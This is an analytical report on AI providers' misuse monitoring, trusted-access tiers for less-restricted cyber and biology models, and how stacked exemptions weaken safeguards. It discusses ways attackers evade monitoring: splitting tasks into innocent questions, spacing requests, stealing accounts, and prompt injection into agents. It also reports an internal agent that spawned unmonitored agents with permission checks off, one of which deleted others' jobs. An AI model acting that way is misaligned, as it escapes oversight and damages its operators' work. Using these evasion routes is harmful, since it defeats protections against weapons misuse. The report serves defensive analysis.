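The third row matters most for a task split into innocent parts. If no single question is suspicious enough for OpenAI's classifier to refer, PSP can store the questions only through sampling. If the rule picked 5% of exchanges, an attacker who sent 40 harmless-looking questions would leave about two in storage, probably too few to show a plan. OpenAI could reduce this problem by referring mildly suspicious exchanges that it would never block. Best-of-N attacks should be much easier for PSP to find,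 since many failed attempts would trigger a referral.

EFS appears to cover more of the traffic, but Help Net Security points out that an attacker could hide from its 30-day window by spacing requests out. In the earlier calculation, someone who asked one question every three days would never have more than ten in the window, so the estimate would stay at about 9% however long the attack lasted. A novice making a biological weapon might well work that slowly, since Anthropic's threat model allows for a project lasting months. Longer storage would help, but customers already object to 30 days.

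Neither system is private in the strongest sense, because software has to decrypt a conversation to examine it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise about what employees can access from one about what the company's systems can access. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its system's design.

Some of this could become easier to check with confidential computing, which runs software in a protected part of a computer that the operator can't inspect. Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its Private Stack team, recommends it in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Remote attestation, a related technique, gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which software is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change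 its monitoring as attackers adapt, and each change is something new for customers to verify.

### What OpenAI can do with a category and a severity

OpenAI uses the signal from PSP to decide whether to act against an account. For example, an alert marked as a severe biological risk could be enough for OpenAI to restrict the account before investigating. Few businesses would trigger such an alert by accident, and those that did could appeal by sharing the relevant conversations. Repeated alerts from one customer would also be informative, even if each was minor.

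Cybersecurity alerts are harder to act on. A firm that tests its clients' defences could trigger severe alerts every day, and more if it also has a model with relaxed refusals. A criminal's alerts would show the same category and severity. OpenAI would lock out many of the people it wants to help if it suspended everyone with such alerts, but waiting for each customer to explain could let a criminal continue in the meantime.

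The signal also has little use beyond the account that produced it. When Anthropic's reviewers could read a flagged conversation, they might have found the name of the company under attack and warned it. OpenAI can't learn the target's name from a category, and it can't study how the attacker got past its classifiers unless the customer agrees to share the conversation.

OpenAI has a stronger option, which it calls Safety Retention. It can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store the exchanges that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them, which gives OpenAI evidence beyond the alert itself.

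But OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before it begins Safety Retention. An honest company would probably cooperate, but a dishonest one could stop its attack or move to another provider before OpenAI starts reading its traffic. Safety Retention may therefore end an attack without revealing what the attacker had already done.

OpenAI can also move a ZDR customer to a less strict arrangement called Private Retention. OpenAI then stores encrypted conversations on its own infrastructure, where the customer can't tamper with them. Its staff can't read them unless the law requires it, so OpenAI lacks the content it would need to judge an alert.

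Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described the disagreement in August as one about who holds the evidence (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS has since moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position, and possibly beyond it, because Anthropic announced that flags go "directly to the customer" without making clear whether it also gets a copy.

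### Which attackers the alerts would catch

Both systems are most useful when a key has been stolen. Anthropic has seen criminals misuse enterprise customers' credentials. A thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time but suspicious over several days, for example if an accounting software company's key is suddenly used to write attack code. The customer is also the right party to alert, because it knows what its staff are working on, can compare the activity with its own login records, and can revoke the key immediately.

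This depends on someone reading the alert promptly. A large bank has a security team working around the clock, but a smaller company might not see a weekend alert until Monday. A thief who has broken into the customer's cloud account, rather than only stealing a key, might also be able to read the alerts or delete the stored conversations.

Alerts should also work fairly well against a rogue employee, because large companies already monitor their staff for misconduct. The company can question the person and check whether the work was authorised, which no AI provider can do. The main exception is an employee who manages the storage or reads the alerts.

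However, a company that catches its own employee attacking someone else may prefer to deal with it quietly. Anthropic's announcement mentions no duty to report confirmed misuse to Anthropic. The employee could then be dismissed and join another approved company without Anthropic knowing about the first incident. PSP is slightly better here because OpenAI would at least have its own record that the alert occurred.

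When the attacker is one of the customer's own users, the investigation depends on how well the customer runs its product. OpenAI makes zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. A company can trace an alert to one person if each user has a separate login, but it may have nobody who is allowed to open the conversation if it has promised users complete confidentiality.

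Neither system offers much protection against an applicant who lied to get approval, or a company that is itself the attacker. The alert goes to the people carrying out the attack, who could learn from it which behaviour to avoid next time. They also control the storage, so they could delete records or withdraw the software's access, though OpenAI's index should show that records are missing. Anthropic could cut off a customer whose storage became unreadable, but its announcement doesn't commit it to doing so.

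Against such a company, the provider must rely mostly on safeguards that don't need the customer's help. Real-time classifiers still block the most obvious requests. OpenAI's category and severity signal also gives it some independent warning, which may be the most important difference between PSP and EFS if Anthropic receives nothing similar. The other main protection is approval, since both providers decide which customers are eligible.

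The customers Anthropic consulted were mostly large banks and well-known companies, which are unlikely to be fronts for attackers. That risk will grow if Anthropic makes EFS broadly available, as it plans to, because smaller, less familiar businesses are harder to check. Anthropic could limit the risk by receiving a category and severity for each alert, as OpenAI does. It would still see no conversations, so customers would lose little of the privacy they asked for.

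## How do customers qualify for models that refuse less?

Customers qualify mainly by proving who they are and where they work, describing what they want to do, and promising to do it lawfully. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme like this for cybersecurity, and both have more selective arrangements for biology. The checks can confirm a person's name and employer but not their intentions. They also don't stop someone who steals an approved account. By a rough calculation, stolen accounts outnumber accounts approved through lying by about nine to one.

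### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Defenders and attackers often send the same request, so OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) set out a plan to loosen restrictions based on who was asking.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue turns off the separate screening that blocks cybersecurity requests to a general-purpose model, but the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

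OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is reserved for Red customers, complied with 95.0%.

A criminal who lied to get into Blue would therefore gain little for this kind of work, while one who got into Red would meet almost no refusals. The figures measure only whether the model complied, not whether its code worked. Blue helps more with routine defensive work, which the screening sometimes blocks by mistake.

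One of OpenAI's test prompts asked for a Mac tool that bypasses macOS password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Of the four setups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester could use such a tool to show a client what a break-in would expose, but a thief could use it to take over accounts.

OpenAI is more cautious with its newer models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A Blue user also gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their workspace has approval for Red.

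Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a limited number of them on November 5. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements, increased monitoring, and made the model check in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work.

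Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, live in a supported region, pass an identity check that shows they are adults, and protect the account with a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in.

Organisations can apply for both tiers. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation submits a form, the verification company Persona checks that the business is genuine, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible. After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects.

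Customers may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product or let outsiders use it, but there is an exception for partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike may put the models into security products and managed services. OpenAI then depends partly on those companies to know their own clients.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

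In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its cyber programme with three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks.

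The table compares the tiers in both programmes.

| Access | Who may apply | User limit | Main security conditions | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Set in each approval | Hardware security key for individuals | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Set in each approval | Single sign-on (one company-controlled login) | None stated |
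| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | Set in each approval | Single sign-on; API requests only from approved internet addresses by default | None stated |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
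| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | 25 | The Red Team conditions plus single sign-on and malware protection | None set |

Applicants for Red Team Access have to show that offensive security is their real work. An in-house team names its leader, gives its approximate size and provides evidence of the company's security programme and the team's skills. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.

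A cybersecurity firm needs only one proof from a different list, which includes industry accreditation and a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The credit is probably the weakest of these, because AI models now find flaws in large numbers and a new company could earn one quickly. Anthropic says that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can ask for more.

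Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems, and they must explain which tasks Red Team Access blocks.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos, a restricted line of models. In April, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to widen access in August. By October, an independent researcher could apply for Mythos through Defense Access and might get an answer within two days.

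Approval doesn't remove every restriction. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Customers can easily get around the last rule by not stating their intent. The classifiers may still block some permitted work.

Approved firms need separate permission to use Claude for clients. Besides managed services, Anthropic now accepts applications for some defensive products that clients use themselves, if clients can't direct the model or see its raw output and data retention is on. It does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. Anthropic can remove firms from the programme if they use Claude for clients without permission.

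### Access for biology

Approval for cyber work does not loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards. A biology customer has to pass Anthropic's separate manual review for an exemption.

Scientists without an exemption can end up with a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised a trusted-access route. A safety margin also blocks some low-risk questions, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

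By September, vetted researchers could seek looser biology safeguards through an invite-only Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs also says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If so, Anthropic's vetting for Mythos mainly controls access to looser safeguards rather than to a more capable model.

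In *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks applicants to verify their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

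Google's closest known equivalent is in cybersecurity, the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon.

The biology routes have stricter eligibility rules. A freelance security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, but a biologist needs an institution for OpenAI's programme and an invitation for Anthropic's. This makes sense because many legitimate security researchers work alone, while research on dangerous pathogens normally needs a laboratory with safety controls.

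Checking a customer's purpose against the institution's mission is also useful. It would flag an accounting firm that asks for help with virology, but it would miss a dangerous scientist at a real virology institute, whose request fits the mission and who already has much of the training that a novice lacks.

### What the checks can establish

Identity is the easiest thing to check. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. These checks make it harder to apply under an invented name or to return after a ban. They are less effective against someone who pays another person to apply for them.

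Organisations provide a legal name, an address and a registration number, all of which a shell company also has. The longer list for small testing firms is harder to fake because it includes a year of existence and evidence of recent work. Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, such as a public register, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

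A check on an organisation does not cover everyone who will use its access. A Defense Access customer can add people without a new application, and on Anthropic's Team plan the access automatically covers every user. Red Team customers can add only members of the team they named. Apart from that limit, Anthropic relies on the customer to know its staff.

An identity check also establishes only the facts it was designed to verify. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

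Intent is much harder to establish than identity. In cybersecurity, it often depends on whether the owner of a system agreed to a test. Someone who submits a redacted contract from last spring has shown that they had a client then, but not that the company they are testing today has agreed to be tested.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that its user sets, partly by simulating the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This should prevent accidental attacks outside that scope, but a user who lies about the scope could still get the model to attack a company that hasn't agreed to it. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring customers to prove that they control a system before the model attacks it, for instance by placing a code on the website. That would be awkward for a testing firm with many clients, but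 each client could place the code itself.

Without such proof, providers rely on customers' legal promises. These matter much less to a criminal who expects to disappear than to an established firm, which could lose its access, its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as an addition to its other safeguards.

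Both companies make monitoring a condition of access, since a person's intentions may show only in how they use the model. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except organisations with an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models.

OpenAI had more trouble explaining its rule. In late October it told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

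Vetting also turns away people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, then invited their owners to apply again. The OpenAI forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* describes a user who lost approved access after more than a month, reapplied as instructed, and was told that their identity could not be verified or that the account was ineligible. Outsiders can't tell whether the original approval or the later rejection was right. OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it, which makes the process harder for attackers to study but leaves honest applicants with little recourse.

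### Why theft may matter more than lying

Suppose 10,000 people or organisations apply to a programme and ten are malicious. If vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, the provider admits one malicious applicant and about 9,490 honest ones. It turns away about 500 honest applicants to stop nine malicious ones.

If attackers take over 0.1% of the approved accounts each year, they gain between nine and ten accounts, in addition to the one obtained by lying. Even if the provider improved its vetting so that a tenth as many liars got through, the total would barely change.

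The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Scenario | Liars approved | Accounts stolen in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Vetting rejects 99% of liars | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Theft rate falls by half | 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 malicious applicants, not ten | 10 | 9.4 | 19.4 |
| Each liar applies up to five times | 4.1 | 9.5 | 13.6 |

These numbers are invented, and neither company publishes the real ones. The comparison depends most on the number of malicious applicants. If a programme becomes known as an easy way to get a powerful hacking tool, more criminals will apply, and lying on applications could become as common as theft.

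The last row is relevant because Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If reviews meet the two-day target, someone could apply to Defense Access five times in under six weeks. The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. The real chance would be lower if reviewers recognised a returning applicant, and higher if the applicant learned from each rejection what evidence to improve.

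A count of accounts also leaves out how long an attacker keeps each one. A successful liar might have access for the whole year, while a thief loses it when the owner notices. In the original example, the nine or ten thieves would have more total time than the liar only if each kept access for more than about 38 days. A thief with only an API key that expires within a week would have far less time than that. Some thieves may also want only free computing time and have no interest in hacking anyone.

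Account theft is probably more common than lying on an application, but an applicant who lies and gets access may do more damage. Detecting stolen accounts quickly is valuable either way, because it reduces the more common problem without turning away honest applicants.

### Which conditions a provider can enforce

Providers can enforce some account protections through their own systems, which is more reliable than asking customers to promise. For example, they can require a hardware security key, which responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect a password and code to reuse. When a Daybreak user registers a key, OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information from the device. A login credential stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, and a user who removes the key can lose approval.

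By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key won't work from the thief's own computer. It could still work from a computer the thief controls inside the customer's network, which is one reason the customer's device security matters.

Anthropic enforces its user limits automatically. If a Red Team customer goes over 75 users in Claude Console, Anthropic's interface for API customers, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the customer is back under the limit. Anthropic also requires API keys to be turned off in workspaces in the two higher tiers, so there are no long-lived keys to steal.

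Other conditions rely on customers' own statements. Anthropic asks Red Team organisations to attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit where those devices can connect. The application process, as described, doesn't include inspecting any of these controls, though Anthropic may discover a false statement after an incident.

Independent audits could fill some of this gap. Anthropic already accepts a recent security certificate as one way for an in-house red team to prove that its company has a security programme. Outside testing firms don't need a certificate and can support their applications with a recent CVE credit, which is not evidence that their laptops are secure. A thief who got into one of those laptops might reach the same model as the firm's testers.

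## When does one privileged status remove several safeguards at once?

One status removes several safeguards when a provider ties them to the same setting, approval or contract. Anthropic did this by accident for eleven months, when a setting on the platforms its contractors used switched off the biological classifiers and stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic also deliberately lets some customers combine looser cyber safeguards with zero data retention. OpenAI approves the two separately, and customers without stored records need a partial substitute for those records before they can use its GPT-6 Cyber model.

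### How a few exempt accounts can dominate the risk

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model has three safeguards and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If they miss independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts get past all three. Now suppose that 1% of harmful attempts come from accounts exempt from two of the safeguards. Those accounts face only one safeguard, so 10% of their attempts succeed:

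0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

The total is now about 0.2%, twice what it was. If 10% of attempts come from exempt accounts, the total is about 1.1%.

More generally, if e is the share of attempts from exempt accounts and m is the share each safeguard misses,

total = (1 − e) × m³ + e × m

Extra safeguards for ordinary users reduce only the first term of this sum, so they can't bring the total below e × m. The table compares adding a fourth safeguard for ordinary users with restoring one of the two safeguards that exempt accounts lost.

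| Attempts from exempt accounts | Total that succeed | Successes that come from exempt accounts | Total with a fourth safeguard for ordinary users | Total with one safeguard restored for exempt accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | None | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 50% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 92% | 1.01% | 0.19% |

At 1%, adding a fourth safeguard and restoring one safeguard on the exempt accounts prevent about the same number of successes. At 10%, the fourth safeguard prevents almost none, while restoring one safeguard on the exempt accounts prevents more than four-fifths.

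The share e counts attempts, not accounts, so it can be large even if a provider exempts very few customers. Vetting keeps it small by turning attackers away, and account theft raises it. It can also rise when the provider improves its other defences, because attackers look for the easiest way in. In the 1% example, a fourth safeguard for ordinary users cuts the total from 0.20% to 0.11%. If that safeguard also pushes the exempt share up to 2%, the total rises to 0.21%. Similarly, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's analysis, Anthropic expects the theft of model weights to become more attractive as the company closes easier routes.

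Real safeguards don't fail independently. Unusual wording may get a request past both the model's refusals and the classifier, so ordinary attempts probably succeed more often than the calculation assumes. If the ordinary success rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, a 1% exempt share would account for only about 9% of the successes. Exemptions therefore matter most at providers whose ordinary safeguards work well.

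Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. A badly designed switch can do this, and so can a stolen password for an account that is exempt from two safeguards.

### The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms

The clearest real case involves the platforms where Anthropic's contractors converse with its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any of that traffic, according to The Next Web's report on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

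The cause was a flag, a marker that software attaches to traffic to show how other systems should treat it. Anthropic had meant this one only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of classifier flags, so nothing from the platforms reached the people who review suspicious conversations.

A switch meant to turn off blocking can easily turn off record-keeping too. A classifier scores each exchange. One piece of software uses the score to decide whether to block the answer, and another saves the score for reviewers. An engineer who wants to turn off blocking can set the first piece to ignore the score, which keeps the record intact. Skipping the classifier entirely is simpler and cheaper, but it leaves no score to save. A contractor would get the answer either way, and reviewers might not notice a problem, because a platform with no recorded flags looks the same as one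 that nobody is misusing.

With blocking and logging gone, the remaining protections were the models' own refusals and the vendors' hiring checks. Anthropic conceded that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of its two weapons threats, in which people with basic technical backgrounds try to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Such a person could probably have gained access by getting a red-teaming job.

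At the earlier illustrative rate of one dangerous user in 100,000, a pool of 50,000 people would have a 39% chance of including at least one.

### What Anthropic's review could and couldn't find

Anthropic had lost the classifier flags but still had the conversations, according to rud.is. It was therefore able to run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had typed during the eleven months to flag harmful biological content.

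Of the 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 rated as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same platforms and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, whereas its threat model assumes weeks of guidance.

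The conclusion is plausible, and the review would probably have found someone who openly asked for a weapons protocol. The review was weaker on red-teaming, where an attacker had the most reason to be because red-teamers have a good excuse for asking about pathogens. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

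Short conversations also provide limited reassurance, because a contractor could have asked a few questions each day for months, starting a new conversation every time. Counting suspicious messages per person would help rule this out. Sonnet 5 might still have missed someone whose questions all looked like coursework, for the same reason that real-time classifiers miss such people.

Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the conversations. If the same flag had applied to a customer with zero data retention, Anthropic would have had no transcripts to search. It could have fixed the switch but would never have learned what people had done while it was off.

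This gap is why Anthropic raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons to "low". The blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the main worry is similar gaps that nobody has found. He wrote that if someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

A second incident in the Risk Report involved an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log or monitor. According to rud.is, the employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks turned off. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

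Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The deleted jobs at least made the problem visible, whereas someone who quietly collects information about a pathogen leaves no such sign.

Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

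### Which exemptions travel together

Providers also link exemptions on purpose, or grant them to the same customers. The table shows how six arrangements affect blocking, stored conversations and human review.

| Arrangement | Blocking | Stored conversations | Human review by the provider | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber programme | Looser for cybersecurity only | Required | Required by default | Chosen workspaces or roles, or everyone on a Team plan |
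| Anthropic cyber programme with a retention exemption | Looser for cybersecurity only | None | None, because there is nothing stored | The customer's internal work |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Fewer refusals when switched on | No change | No change | API, ChatGPT and Codex, where an administrator enables it |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR | Fewer refusals when switched on | In the customer's own storage | None by default; OpenAI gets a category and severity | Approved internal projects |
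| Google master agreement | No change | None for most of Google's own models | None where nothing is stored | Google's generative AI services |
| Microsoft managed customer | Off, if Microsoft approves | None, if Microsoft approves a separate request | Ends along with storage | OpenAI models on Azure, with stricter rules for some advanced ones |

Anthropic links the retention and cyber exemptions most directly. According to Anthropic, a customer with a retention exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos can use every model in the cyber programme with zero data retention. A bank that obtained its exemption to protect financial records could therefore let its penetration testers use Claude Mythos with looser cyber classifiers and no stored conversations.

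The account still has some protection, because Anthropic's classifiers keep running and Anthropic keeps their results. Those results help less once the classifier allows exploit development, because it may not flag work it permits. The combination is available only for a company's internal work.

Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but in October it said that Amazon Bedrock did not yet support this for the cyber programme. It therefore limited the programme on Bedrock, for the time being, to organisations with a retention exemption, so every member there had both looser blocking and no stored conversations. Anthropic plans to admit customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would restore part of the missing protection.

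At OpenAI, approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval for Daybreak. According to OpenAI, a customer with zero data retention who wants GPT-6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing. In the earlier calculation, this restores part of a safeguard for the exempt account where the model refuses least.

OpenAI still links some approvals. An organisation approved for Daybreak through the API also has approval for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and vice versa. Approval for Red also reduces refusals on some models for the organisation's Blue users, even if the organisation applied only so that a small team could do penetration testing.

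A company that gets managed status from Microsoft under false pretences can apply to turn off content filters and, on a separate form, to end the storage of its prompts. A Google customer with a master agreement can use a fine-tuned copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may refuse fewer requests than the original, without routine logging of prompts.

These programmes seem to affect rate limits less than any other safeguard. Rate limits cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period, which matters because some attacks need hundreds of attempts. Anthropic applies the same usage limits to Mythos as to Fable, so joining the cyber programme does not by itself let a customer send more requests. OpenAI does not list higher limits among Daybreak's changes.

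The more widely an approval applies, the more a thief can gain from a single account. Anthropic's approval covers only one organisation, so a company with two Anthropic organisations has to apply twice. But within one organisation, a customer can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, and can add another later without a new application. A thief who took over an administrator's account might be able to turn on the looser safeguards in places where the customer had never used them.

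Exemptions also extend to any AI agents the customer runs. Outsiders can sometimes influence those agents through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads and follows. An attacker who did this to an exempt scientist's agent could use the exemption without stealing a key or passing vetting.

Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get significant help with a biological weapon by hijacking AI agents. It argues that hijacked agents would also be valuable as a source of free computing, yet nobody is known to have built a large operation to exploit them. That is good evidence that hijacking is not a cheap, large-scale business, but weaker evidence about a patient attacker who targets a particular laboratory, since that attacker needs only one agent and would have no reason to advertise it.

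### Keeping records when blocking is off

The most useful lesson from the feedback platforms is that the setting that controls blocking should not also control logging. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering commentary that shares its subject's name, recommends logging that stays on regardless of the blocking setting. A classifier could still score every exchange on an exempt account and save the result, while the blocking software ignores it. This uses computing time, which may be why someone would want to skip it, but it doesn't interrupt the customer's work.

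The commentary also suggests a separate service that issues a receipt for each request before the model answers it. The receipt would record an identifier and the settings that applied, and nobody could change it afterwards. Another program would then match receipts against other records and report any gaps. On the feedback platforms, it would have found receipts for 133 million exchanges with no matching classifier results. The gap would have been obvious within a day, even to someone who didn't know about the flag.

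A provider can also send dangerous test requests and check that the classifiers catch them, as Anthropic already did on Amazon's and Google's clouds. The same test on the feedback platforms would have exposed the gap almost immediately. The tests need to come from every type of account, including exempt ones, because a test from an ordinary account would have passed throughout the eleven months. For an exempt account, the system should save a flag but not block the request.

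Planted tests are worth the effort because safeguards can stop working without anyone noticing. In another failure from the Risk Report, Anthropic misconfigured filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders. Human feedback is part of how Anthropic develops models, so the plan could cover the platforms where the gap occurred, but the public version does not mention them.

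### Watching exempt accounts more closely

Some providers already require more record-keeping where they block less. Besides Anthropic's retention rule, customers who use the cyber programme through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. This arrangement suits most customers, since a penetration tester usually cares more about getting an answer than about whether it is recorded.

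Records also become more valuable as a project gets longer. If a reviewer or monitoring system had an independent 10% chance of noticing something wrong in each request, a project of 30 requests would have a 96% chance of being noticed at least once. A classifier that blocked 90% of requests would stop more of them, but an attacker could keep trying. With neither safeguard, there is no chance of detecting misuse from the content of the requests.

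This works only if someone examines the records. Anthropic samples some categories of traffic at just 0.2% when it monitors its own employees' AI use for misbehaving models, according to rud.is. At that rate, a project of 30 requests would have about a 6% chance of having at least one examined. A provider can review a much larger share of the traffic from a few hundred exempt users than from the general public. Anthropic also hopes that by January it will have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

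More logging conflicts with zero data retention, so when a customer wants both exemptions, the provider has to choose which one to limit. OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Cyber is a compromise, though Private Safety Processing helps much less when the customer is the attacker. A stricter provider could refuse the combination for its most dangerous models, but it would lose some banks and defence contractors that need both.

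### Separating approvals and limiting each exemption

Separate approvals help only if the reviewers look at different evidence. Suppose two exemptions each require a review, and each review wrongly approves 1% of malicious applicants. If the reviews are independent, 0.01% of malicious applicants get both exemptions. If both reviews accept the same business registration and security certificate, someone who fakes those documents gets both, and the share rises to nearly 1%. A provider could make the second review more useful by asking why the applicant needs both exemptions. For example, if a company's lawyers can't have their conversations stored, the reviewer could ask why the same applies to its penetration testing team.

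Two approvals don't protect against account theft if the same account has both exemptions. Anthropic advises customers with more than one tier to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. The same approach would work for other exemptions. A bank could keep zero data retention for the teams that handle customer data and turn retention on for its red team, so there would be records of what a thief did with a stolen red-team login. The bank would give up little as long as the red team doesn't put customer data into the model.

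Separation by subject is easier for a provider to enforce. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards unchanged, so someone who steals a penetration tester's login gets no extra access for work on pathogens. Separating subjects also limits the damage from a mistaken approval, because reviewers need to be right about only one field.

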